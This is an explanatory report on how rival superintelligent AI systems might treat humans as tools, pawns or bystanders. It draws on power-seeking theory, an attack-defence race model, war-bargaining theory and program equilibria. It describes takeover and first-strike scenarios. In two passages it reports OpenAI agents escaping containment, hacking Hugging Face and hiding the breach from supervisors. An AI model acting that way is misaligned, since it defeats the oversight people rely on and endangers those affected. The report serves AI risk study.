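# Competition between superintelligent AI systems: would humans be tools, pawns or bystanders?

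## What the question is and what the terms mean

In competition between superintelligent AI systems, two or more systems, each far more capable than any human, pursue different goals in places where people live. The situation is hypothetical, since nobody has built such a system. Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers ask whether the rivals would put people to work, bargain and fight over them, or carry on as if they were not there.

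Suppose a town lies in a river valley below a hydroelectric dam. One AI system aims to prove as many mathematical theorems as it can, and it wants the dam's electricity to run its computers. Another aims to send probes to other stars and wants the same electricity to smelt metal. Neither wishes the townspeople harm. Each could easily outwit the town council, its lawyers and its police, so within the valley each system has reason to fear only the other. We can't easily tell in advance whether this would help the town. The two systems might check each other and leave room for the town, but they might also divide the valley between them or wreck it.

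### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, including strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses almost the same definition. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for systems that surpass the brightest human minds in every domain, or even all of humanity combined, and calls a system that can automate most human tasks "artificial general intelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of their September 2026 bill, sets a much lower bar. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which on a loose reading covers models already on sale. Human courts, armies and engineers who can cut the power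 are still obstacles to a system that only matches people. The question in this report arises once they are no longer much of an obstacle.

Saying that an AI system "wants" something is a claim about its behaviour and does not imply that it has feelings. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Tarsney describes the alignment problem as making sure that such agents "want what we want them to want". An aligned system's goals include human welfare as humans understand it, while a misaligned system's goals leave human welfare out or distort it.

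Misalignment comes in degrees, and much depends on which degree a writer means. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers the extreme case, a system that gives human welfare zero weight. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the usual definitions are much broader. Under them, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned because its goal is undesirable, even though it endangered no one. Many cases lie between these two. A system that gave the townspeople one part in a million of its concern might well spare the valley if it lost little by doing so, whereas the system in Thompson's model would spare it only if it gained by doing so.

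Rival AI systems are systems with different goals, none of which can simply overrule the others. The number of machines is a poor guide to the number of rivals, because a thousand copies working on one assignment count as one party to a dispute. Kaj Sotala, who wrote a series of blog posts on AI risk scenarios, observed in an April 2016 post that when AIs share their goals and pool their information, the difference between many cooperating AIs and one AI with many parts becomes a matter of degree.

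An outcome is unipolar if one AI system ends up shaping the future, and multipolar if several do. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the problem of estimating how likely a unipolar outcome is "the polarity problem". A multipolar outcome need not be violent. AI systems that agree to divide the dam's output and keep to the agreement are still rivals, because each has its own goal and the strength to defend it.

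### Why rivals would want the same things

The theorem-prover and the probe-builder have no goal in common, yet they come into conflict over the dam. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) names the two parts of an argument that such conflicts would be normal. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily have good intentions. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because a few things help with nearly everything. The theorem-prover can't prove theorems if somebody switches it off, the probe-builder won't launch probes if somebody rewrites its goals, and both can use energy, metal and information. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) had already argued that almost all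 advanced systems would protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, and warned that a system with harmless goals could therefore still do harm.

A rival especially strengthens the motive for security. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first sufficiently powerful system would find it useful to prevent any other agent from becoming strong enough to block its plans, and that later systems, expecting this, would prepare defences. Each system then has a reason to hold more energy, hardware and territory than its own project needs, because the other might use them first.

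Researchers disagree about how much all this predicts. Tarsney put the thesis into a mathematical model in which an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and always picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its goals at random, favouring no outcome in advance and excluding no set of preferences. A thing is a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with such random goals would more likely than not pursue it. Power meets this test under each of several definitions that Tarsney tries. But Tarsney also proves that no notion of power of this kind can rank every pair of options, so in many situations knowing that an agent favours power isn't enough to predict what it will do next. The thesis predicts more about agents with a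 good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Closely matched rivals, like those in the valley, are far from absolute power while they stay matched, so the theory predicts least about them during that time and most when one of them sees a chance to win.

Thorstad disputes a different step in the argument, the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but concern for other people, fairness and the law could still rule out robbing a bank, even with no risk of arrest. The claim that most agents would seek power is stronger than the claim that power would help them, and the claim that they would seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is far stronger still. Predictions of catastrophe depend on this last claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments establish nothing that strong.

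A conflict over the dam requires much less, only that two systems want enough of the same electricity. But what happens to the town depends heavily on Thorstad's point, because the other things a system cares about would limit what it does to get that electricity.

Thorstad also doubts that training would produce agents with so few scruples. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chat model. Thorstad told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can recognise what people would object to in a hypothetical case and still do such things in practice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts an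 example. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. They acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their human supervisors had asked, and they tried to hide it.

Competition also matters, and an argument about a single agent's character does not address it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), systems that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to systems that do. If so, the scruples that Thorstad counts on would put a system at a disadvantage, though how large a disadvantage is a separate question.

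### Three fates and a fourth

The possible outcomes for the townspeople differ in whether any AI system needs something that people supply and whether any gives weight to what people want.

Suppose the theorem-prover keeps the dam's engineers on because feeding and housing them costs less than building machines to do their jobs. It needs their work but gives no weight to their wishes. The engineers are tools, meaning humans whose work an AI system uses because the work is worth more than it costs. They are safe as long as that remains true, and their comfort matters to the system only as far as it affects their work on the turbines.

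Now suppose machines run the dam, but the town council holds legal title to the river, and both systems have so far found it convenient to respect such titles. The probe-builder offers the town a cure for heart disease in return for its signature. The theorem-prover threatens to cut off the town's electricity if it signs. The townspeople are now pawns, because their consent is valuable only for its effect on the rival system. A pawn is a human, group or state whose allegiance, assets or safety AI systems use in competing with each other. Of the three roles, only this one requires rival systems. A lone superintelligence might still employ the engineers or ignore the town, but it would have no competitor for the council's signature.

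If both tests come out negative, the townspeople are bystanders. No AI system seeks to use or harm them, but the systems' actions still affect them. For example, cooling the new computers takes half the river's water, and the fields below the dam dry out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the wartime version when they write that humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of conflict between AI systems.

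Bystanders can also be left unharmed. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay that borrows from evolutionary biology, compares the indifference of a powerful AI system with people's indifference towards other species. Most people never think about plankton, and this does the plankton no harm. People have been just as indifferent to many rainforest plants and animals, but have done them great damage. The difference is whether the stronger party's projects take up the space where the weaker party lives. The essay also offers bees as a case of mutual benefit, since people who understand pollination have a selfish reason to keep bees thriving. By the tests above, bees are tools, though they are treated rather well. Each of the essay's examples involves only two species or groups, with no third party competing for the weaker one, so the essay has no equivalent of a pawn.

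The fourth possibility is that people keep a protected place. Perhaps the theorem-prover's makers managed to give it some concern for the town, so it leaves the residents enough water and power and defends them against its rival. The second test is then positive. But the rival can put pressure on the theorem-prover by threatening the town. It therefore makes sense to apply the tests to each system in turn, because one system's concern for people can make them useful to another.

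People could also be protected without passing either test. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson likens people among vastly more capable machines to retirees choosing a country. The retirees have few skills to sell, but they could live on their property if the machines kept the peace among themselves through a law that also covered the retirees. No machine would have to need the retirees or care about them. The tests sort people by what AI systems want from them, but rules that the systems keep for their own reasons could still change the outcome.

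The same person can meet more than one of these fates. An engineer at the dam may be a tool at work, a pawn when the council votes and a bystander when the well runs dry. An AI system might also attack people because they themselves threaten it, for instance because they could build another superintelligence. Tarsney lists killing or enslaving humanity to forestall such threats among researchers' worries. Even a system with no rival could have this motive.

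### Where the question came from

Hanson's essay followed two conversations. When asked what sort of robots they would like, most students in a law and economics class wanted weak, low-status ones. Two dozen experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but insisted that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked the importance of shared law.

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses scenarios with many AIs. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the first part of that chapter, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. It adds that forecasting such a scenario requires an account of how the agents interact, which isn't needed for forecasts about a single AI. That part of the chapter, "Of horses and men", is largely about labour. Cheap machine substitutes could pull wages below what a human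 needs to live on, while the owners of capital grew very rich.

In a 2016 post, Sotala disputed the suggestion that conflict between AIs would be good news because humanity could play them off against each other. Sotala argued that people might just as easily be "caught in the crossfire", and that superintelligent agents would be more likely to manipulate humans than to be manipulated by them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later concluded, tentatively, that several superintelligences would be safer for people than one, provided they did not fall into persistent conflict.

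Many early writers assumed that a single system would win outright. As more laboratories have reached similar capabilities, more writers have assumed there will be many systems, though some still expect a single winner. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first developer of superintelligence gains an overwhelming advantage and keeps control of its system. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control and most likely their lives. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work, but the economy and the system of states remain recognisable. Rivalry between superintelligences becomes a realistic concern if the dominance doctrine is wrong about there being one winner and the extinction doctrine is right about the loss of control.

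As of December 2026, several companies have models of similar strength. The models work in teams, and the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack showed that a very large team can pursue a single goal against its supervisors' instructions. None of these models is superintelligent, and the competition is still between companies and governments. A lead of a few months has so far brought some customers and prestige. It might matter much more to a developer whose system could improve itself.

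## Whether several AI systems would stay closely matched

Two systems can compete for the dam only if both survive long enough. Suppose the theorem-prover is built four months before the probe-builder. It could spend those months proving theorems, or making sure that the probe-builder never becomes strong enough to compete for the electricity. If it stopped the probe-builder, the town's fate would depend on the theorem-prover's goals alone.

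### The race between attack and defence

The Lag-Attack-Defense model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treats the problem as a race with four durations. Takeoff time (T) is how long a system takes, once it exists, to start acting on its own goals and become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The lag (L) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's. Attack time (A) and defence time (D) are how long a system needs after takeoff to complete an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place, such as erasing it from every computer it runs on.

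The theorem-prover starts at time zero, so it can strike at T + A. The probe-builder starts at L and is safe from L + T + D. The theorem-prover therefore wins outright if

T + A < L + T + D

and, since T stands on both sides, this is the same as

A < L + D.

Both systems have to go through takeoff, so its length does not affect the gap between attack and defence. A ten-year takeoff delays both by ten years. This is surprising, given how much of the debate about a single dominant AI concerns the speed of takeoff.

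The lag stays in the calculation because only the probe-builder has to make it up. If attacks and defences both take ten days to prepare and the lag is one day, the theorem-prover strikes a day before the probe-builder's defence is ready. For the probe-builder to survive, its defence time plus the lag must be shorter than the theorem-prover's attack time. Its chances of a successful first strike are much worse, because its attack time plus the lag would have to be shorter than the theorem-prover's defence time (L + A < D).

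Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. The leader is certain to win if the lag alone is longer than the attack, or if the defence alone is. That settles four of the six possible orderings. Their example is someone who expects lags of months, attacks and defences of days, and defences that take about half as long as attacks:

| Longest to shortest | Probability | Outcome |
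|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One system wins |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One system wins |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One system wins |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One system wins |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact durations |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact durations |

The four rows in which the leader is certain to win add up to 0.92, which is a minimum because the leader can also win in the other two. For example, an attack that takes ten days fails against a lag of three days and a defence of two, but succeeds against a lag of seven and a defence of five. Almost all of the 0.92 comes from the two rows with the longest lag, so the estimate largely restates the belief that lags last months and attacks last days.

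Another of the paper's examples reverses the result. The lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and each follows a bell curve, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. On average, the lag plus the defence time falls short of the attack time by 12. The standard deviation of that difference is the square root of 9 + 9 + 1, or about 4.4, so the leader wins only if the result is at least 2.75 or so standard deviations better for it than average, which has a probability of about 0.003. The odds are very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. With the other numbers fixed, an average lag of 27 makes the odds even, and a lag of 33 brings the leader's chance back to about 0.92.

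Whether both systems survive also depends on the speed of conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the laggard is 51 behind, so the leader wins by one unit. If scarce resources make attacks and defences take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence is ready after 75 + 51 = 126, so both systems survive. If greater ability instead halves the original times, the attack takes 50, which is less than the lag alone, and the laggard loses even with an instant defence. So if greater ability speeds up conflict, more capable superintelligences must have started closer together to balance each other.

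Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on computer security research to assess whether attacks are quicker than defences. Suppose the probe-builder's software has a hundred flaws, and each side has time to find one. There is only a one in a hundred chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. Attack is much easier at this point, but the advantage shifts as both sides put in more effort, because a defender who has found and repaired all hundred flaws leaves none for the attacker to use. Developers could therefore help a later system survive by finding and repairing its weaknesses before it exists.

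### Which assumptions carry the result

The paper circulated as a draft for comment and seems not to have been published since. It lists eight assumptions. In the simple model, there are only two systems and one round, each system knows which of them is ahead, the leader always attacks, and the systems cannot bargain. The outcome is certain once the durations are fixed.

The assumption that the leader attacks automatically matters less than one might expect. In a later version of the model, the leader weighs what it would gain from victory against what it would lose from failure, both compared with leaving the rival alone. A leader with a 0.92 chance of winning has odds of 11.5 to 1, so it holds back only if the loss from a failed attack would be more than 11.5 times the gain from victory. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the loss could be large if the rival retaliated or refused to trade,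 but without a substantial penalty of this kind, they expect the leader to attack in most cases.

Extra rivals make a bigger difference. To end up alone, a leader must beat every one of them, and it has to divide its resources among the attacks. If its chance against each were 0.92 and the results were independent, its chance of beating two rivals would be about 0.85, and of beating nine about 0.47. In practice, the results would not be independent, since a leader with a very good method of attack might use it on everyone, and rivals further behind would be easier to beat. Even so, more rivals would make it less likely that the leader ends up alone.

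Uncertainty about who is ahead also gives a system more reason to spend its first weeks on defence. If it thinks it is equally likely to be six months ahead or six months behind, it has to consider that a rival may already be preparing to strike, and being caught undefended is the worst outcome it can face.

The assumption of equal takeoff times is a simplification, and dropping it weakens the result that speed is irrelevant. If making a system safe also slows its development, an aligned system that starts late must make up for both the late start and the extra delay. A system that develops unusually quickly could make up for a late start. The assumption that the systems cannot bargain is the most contestable, since two systems that can make binding agreements might never fight. The next section discusses this assumption.

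### How fast a lead would have to grow

A leader might also win without a decisive attack, by growing until its rival no longer matters. This requires its capability to double in a time much shorter than its lead over the rival. With a four-month lead, the leader would be about 26 per cent more capable than its rival if capability doubles every year, but more than 100,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

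Growth at a steady percentage rate keeps the ratio between the two systems constant, because the probe-builder follows the same curve four months later. Diminishing returns let the laggard catch up, while accelerating growth widens the gap. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an example of acceleration in which one project has a six-month lead and takeoff lasts a year for each: nine months to reach the point where the system drives most of its own improvement, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival's system starts to drive most of its own improvement.

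Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the curve makes no difference in their model, because a finished defence always holds however capable the attacker is. They accept that the shape would matter if the chance of victory depended on relative capability. This seems more realistic, at least for large gaps in capability, since a defence designed by a system of roughly human ability may not stop a superintelligence for long.

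Several things could keep the doubling time from becoming very short. If a system improves by training a successor, and the training takes three to six months, a leader four months ahead completes about one round before its rival begins. Building more chips and power stations takes months or years. Returns to research may also diminish, since each equal reduction in a language model's prediction error has so far required multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount. But a system could rewrite the software around its trained network without a new training run, and it might find ways of learning that nobody uses today.

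The time needed for physical experiments also limits how far one system can pull ahead. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares an ordinary agent with a superintelligent one in simulated research tasks. On easy tasks the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast, because there was little to speed up. Raising the noise to 75 per cent, which filled the search with unproductive hypotheses, increased its advantage to 7.5 times. Its own time rose only from 12 steps to 13, so the larger advantage came from the ordinary agent's wasted effort. If each step is an experiment that takes a fixed time, further intelligence can't shorten the total by much. Two superintelligences that both needed close to the minimum number of steps would finish at about the same time, even if one were considerably cleverer. The simulation supports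 this only for work that depends on experiments, and breaking into a rival's computers may need very few.

### The evidence from 2026

Today's leading AI developers are closely matched by the standards of most industries. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capability index. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is doubtful. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or about four months. At that rate, the three-point gap between the leading companies is roughly seven weeks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap between open-weight and closed models has widened slightly since October 2025.

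Gaps in hacking ability matter more for the attack times in the model and appear to be somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Although these lags are short for a business, they may be long for a war. If leading laboratories are seven weeks apart and a defence takes one week, both systems survive only if an attack takes more than eight weeks. Cornering the chip market or persuading a legislature to ban a competitor would probably take longer, but deleting a rival's trained network or planting subtle errors in its training code might take days. The calculation assumes that the gaps between takeoffs will resemble today's gaps between models,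 which could be wrong if the decisive advance is an unpredictable jump.

One recent result favours the attacker. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, could turn published security repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker can learn from a repair where the flaw was, so the time needed for defence includes installing the repair as well as writing it. A superintelligence could perhaps update its own machines almost at once, but it would have a harder time updating power stations and networks that other people run.

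The most direct evidence on whether leads will grow is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings at length. Most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in research, and none of it came from faster growth in training compute. The evaluators saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but they were not confident about this and had changed their minds several times.

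A twofold speed-up means that scores on a test index rise at twice the earlier pace, and those scores don't translate into odds of winning a conflict. If every developer speeds up equally, a rival that is behind reaches the leader's current level in half the time. If only the leader speeds up, then at 1.9 times the old pace it gains nearly eleven months of old-pace progress on its rivals every year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. METR offers two others, that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models or that the company's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

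Training time slows a leading developer less than it used to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the completion dates of three unreleased Anthropic models: July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Training runs can overlap, so we can't tell from the dates how long each one took. But judging by these dates, a developer four months ahead could finish two or three new models before its rival reached the leader's current level.

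Unreleased models also make it hard to know who leads. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who gave as one reason that the evidence might show others how to go faster. Such secrecy has two opposite effects on the number of rivals. It lengthens the lag by making the leader harder to copy, but it also leaves each side unsure of its position, which in the Lag-Attack-Defense model is a reason to defend rather than attack.

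On this evidence, several developers would probably enter takeoff within months of one another. No measurement yet implies a doubling time short enough to turn a lead of a few months into overwhelming superiority. But that lead would be more than enough if a decisive attack takes only days. The disagreement over whether there would be one winner or many is therefore mainly about how long it takes to disable a prepared rival, and tests of present models provide little evidence on that.

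### How many rivals a million copies make

Copies that share a goal count as one rival, so millions of copies of a few models might amount to only a few rivals. Suppose a model's deepest goals come from its original training and customers adapt it only by giving it instructions. A copy that schedules trains and a copy that designs bridges would then have different jobs but the same underlying goals, and each could expect the other to take its side in a conflict. If three to ten companies can train the most capable models, there would be three to ten blocs, each made up of all the copies of one company's model.

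The blocs could split into many smaller parties if each customer retrains its copy enough to change its goals, so that the missile-defence system ends up with different goals from the traffic controller. Even copies with identical training might compete, depending on what their goals are. A thousand copies of the theorem-prover all have the same goal of getting more theorems proved, regardless of which copy proves them. But if each copy's goal were to keep *itself* running, they would have a thousand different goals and might compete for the same computers.

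The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together, which is some evidence for blocs. But they shared an assignment as well as a model, so the episode doesn't show whether copies with conflicting assignments would have cooperated.

A leader that had to defeat a million independent systems would have almost no chance of ending up alone, while one with only two rival blocs might manage it. Even a few blocs can hold a leader back, though, if they act together. Suppose the strongest of five controls 28 per cent of the world's computing power and the others 18 per cent each. It outmatches any one of them, but the other four together have more than twice its resources. Such a coalition needs time to notice the danger and organise, so it protects better against a leader that grows slowly than against one that can strike in a week. Its members must also be able to trust one another, and if they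 can, they might prefer to offer the leader a deal or even merge with it.

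## How rival AI systems would settle their disputes

Suppose neither system eliminated the other during takeoff, so the theorem-prover and the probe-builder are both established in the valley and both still want the dam. A war would burn out computers, bring down transmission lines and divert electricity to weapons. Both would do better to agree beforehand on a division that reflects who would probably win, because they would keep what the war would have destroyed. If they fight anyway, something must have prevented that agreement.

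### What a war is worth to each side

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put this puzzle into a simple model of two states, which applies to the valley with little change. If the dam's output is worth 1, the winner of a war takes all of it. The theorem-prover would win with probability 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the theorem-prover and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the probe-builder. The probe-builder prefers any share above 0.2 to war, so it will let the theorem-prover have up to 0.8. Both sides would therefore prefer any division that gives the theorem-prover between 0.6 and 0.8 to war.

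More generally, if side A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are a and b, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

p − a and p + b.

The range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If one side is much more likely to win, the range shifts but does not disappear. If the theorem-prover's chance of winning were 0.95, both sides would still prefer any division that gave it more than 0.85.

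This calculation counts the two systems' losses but not the town's. One of the two main claims in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is that a conflict that is a heavy loss by human standards may not be one by the standards of the AI systems fighting it. A system that keeps copies of itself elsewhere and can rebuild its machines with few resources might lose only 0.01 in a war. If both systems were like that, the range of deals both would accept would shrink to between 0.69 and 0.71. A deal would still be possible, but a small mistake by either system could prevent it.

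They also claim that AI systems might fail to avoid conflicts that harm even the systems themselves, because being capable isn't enough to prevent them. Fearon's model shows what makes such conflicts hard to avoid.

### When neither side knows what the other knows

The systems may disagree about who would win. If the probe-builder puts its own chance at 0.6 instead of 0.3, it won't accept less than 0.5. The theorem-prover, which puts its own chance at 0.7, won't accept less than 0.6, so no division satisfies both. Their estimates add up to 1.3, which is 0.3 too much, while their combined losses from war would be only 0.2. Whenever the excess optimism is larger than the combined losses, there is no deal both would accept.

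Perfectly rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so if they disagree, at least one knows something the other doesn't. Sharing that information is difficult because each side gains from appearing stronger than it is, and a side with a real advantage may lose it by proving it. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. His estimate relied on good intelligence and a plan that the Russians didn't know about. Japan could not explain the plan without spoiling it, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe unsupported claims.

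If an AI system reveals a flaw it has found in its rival's software, the rival repairs it, but if it keeps the flaw secret, the rival overestimates its chances of winning a conflict and demands too much in negotiations.

A side may also have private information about how much damage a war would do to it. Suppose the theorem-prover thinks there is one chance in three that a war would do 0.1 of damage to the probe-builder, and two chances in three that it would do 0.25. A demand for 0.8 is safe, since either kind of probe-builder would accept it. A demand for 0.95 succeeds only against the more vulnerable kind and otherwise leads to war, but on average it brings in 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.83. The theorem-prover therefore does better by running a one-in-three risk of war. Asking the probe-builder how vulnerable it is wouldn't help, because both kinds would give the same answer. Fearon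 proves a version of this result, in which letting the threatened side speak first doesn't change the risk of war, as long as the other side doesn't choose its demand at random.

### When promises cannot be enforced

Suppose both systems know everything, including that the theorem-prover is growing faster. The theorem-prover's chance of winning a war is 0.7 today and will be 0.95 next year. By then, war will be worth 0.85 to it, so it will never concede more than 0.15. The probe-builder can fight now, which is worth 0.2 to it, or wait and get at most 0.15, so it fights now.

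Both systems would prefer a permanent division of 0.7 to 0.3. The theorem-prover would promise one, but next year it will be able to demand more, and nobody can make it keep its word. In Fearon's account, the declining side in a preventive war of this kind attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even if it doesn't expect to be attacked and neither side is mistaken or malicious. German leaders seriously risked war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to keep getting stronger.

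The theorem-prover could offer to compensate the probe-builder in advance, but the most it can offer is the dam's entire output until its own strength has grown. A year of full output followed by 0.15 of the rest is worth about 0.24 of the total to the probe-builder if the dam will run for ten years, so it accepts, but only about 0.19 if the dam will run for twenty, so it fights. Advance compensation works when the period before the shift in strength makes up a fair part of the whole future. For systems that expect to last for centuries and may overtake each other within months, that period would be a tiny part of the future.

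The theorem-prover could instead give up some of the strength it is about to gain. If it handed over enough computer chips to hold its future chance of winning at 0.85, it could later concede up to 0.25, and the probe-builder would have no reason to attack. European powers did something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a state that gained territory let its neighbours make gains to compensate.

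A large advantage from striking first creates the same trouble. Suppose the theorem-prover has a 0.85 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.55 chance if the probe-builder does. To refrain from attacking, the theorem-prover needs at least 0.75 of the dam and the probe-builder at least 0.35. These shares add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares such opponents to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't credibly promise not to shoot each other in the back. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds a common mechanism behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. In both examples here, peace fails because a change in timing alters the odds by more than 0.2, the combined cost of war.

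Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars between states by themselves, since the governments of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. Rival AI systems whose abilities change from month to month have no such record of peace. If a decisive attack takes only days, as in some versions of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's race between attack and defence, the first-strike advantage is probably the most dangerous of the obstacles to a settlement between superintelligent systems.

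### When the prize cannot be divided

Perhaps the theorem-prover needs 90% of the dam's output to run its computers. A 70% share would then be worthless to it, and it would prefer a gamble for the whole dam.

In theory, a lottery solves this. A draw that gives the theorem-prover a 0.7 chance of winning the dam matches its odds in a war but destroys nothing, so the draw is worth 0.7 to the theorem-prover and 0.3 to its rival, while a war is worth 0.6 and 0.2. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But if the theorem-prover loses the draw, it has nothing, and a war is still worth 0.6 to it, so it has reason to fight anyway. Powell concludes that indivisible prizes should count as a commitment problem. This seems right for the valley, since the two systems could share almost anything if they could trust each other to honour a lottery.

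### Reading each other's code

Human leaders can't inspect a rival's mind to check whether a promise is sincere. AI systems are software, so in principle they could show each other the programs that govern their behaviour. This might both reveal hidden information and make promises believable.

Game theorists study the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet only once both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2.

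In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both get 2 points. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium.

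This solution is very brittle, because renaming one variable makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point this out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* and study programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. Each program could end up simulating the other simulating it, without end. A program can avoid this by cooperating outright in, say, 5 per cent of cases, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying what it does. The chain of simulations then stops after about twenty steps on average. A player who always defects against this program earns only 1.1 points, compared with 2 for cooperating.

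A third design relies on proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites work by Barasz and co-authors on programs that cooperate only if they can prove certain facts about their opponent's code. The simplest one cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and with enough time each program finds it. Opponents can't exploit these programs, because they never cooperate without a proof that the opponent will too.

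In the valley, the theorem-prover could write its promise into its own program. If the code gives the probe-builder a 0.3 share of the dam even after the theorem-prover's chance of winning a war has risen to 0.95, and the probe-builder can confirm this, the probe-builder no longer has a reason to start a preventive war.

The games assume, however, that the program a player submits is the one that runs, and that nobody can replace it later. A real system could show its rival one program and run another, or keep a second copy on a server that the rival doesn't know about. To rule this out, the rival would have to find all of the system's hardware and inspect it as well as the code.

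The short program that runs one of today's language models is almost no help in predicting the model's behavior, which depends on billions of numbers set by training. Nobody has found a list of goals among those numbers, and there may not be one. Superintelligent systems could redesign themselves to be readable if that led to better bargains, but this would take time, and a system might avoid making itself readable to an enemy that had not yet done the same.

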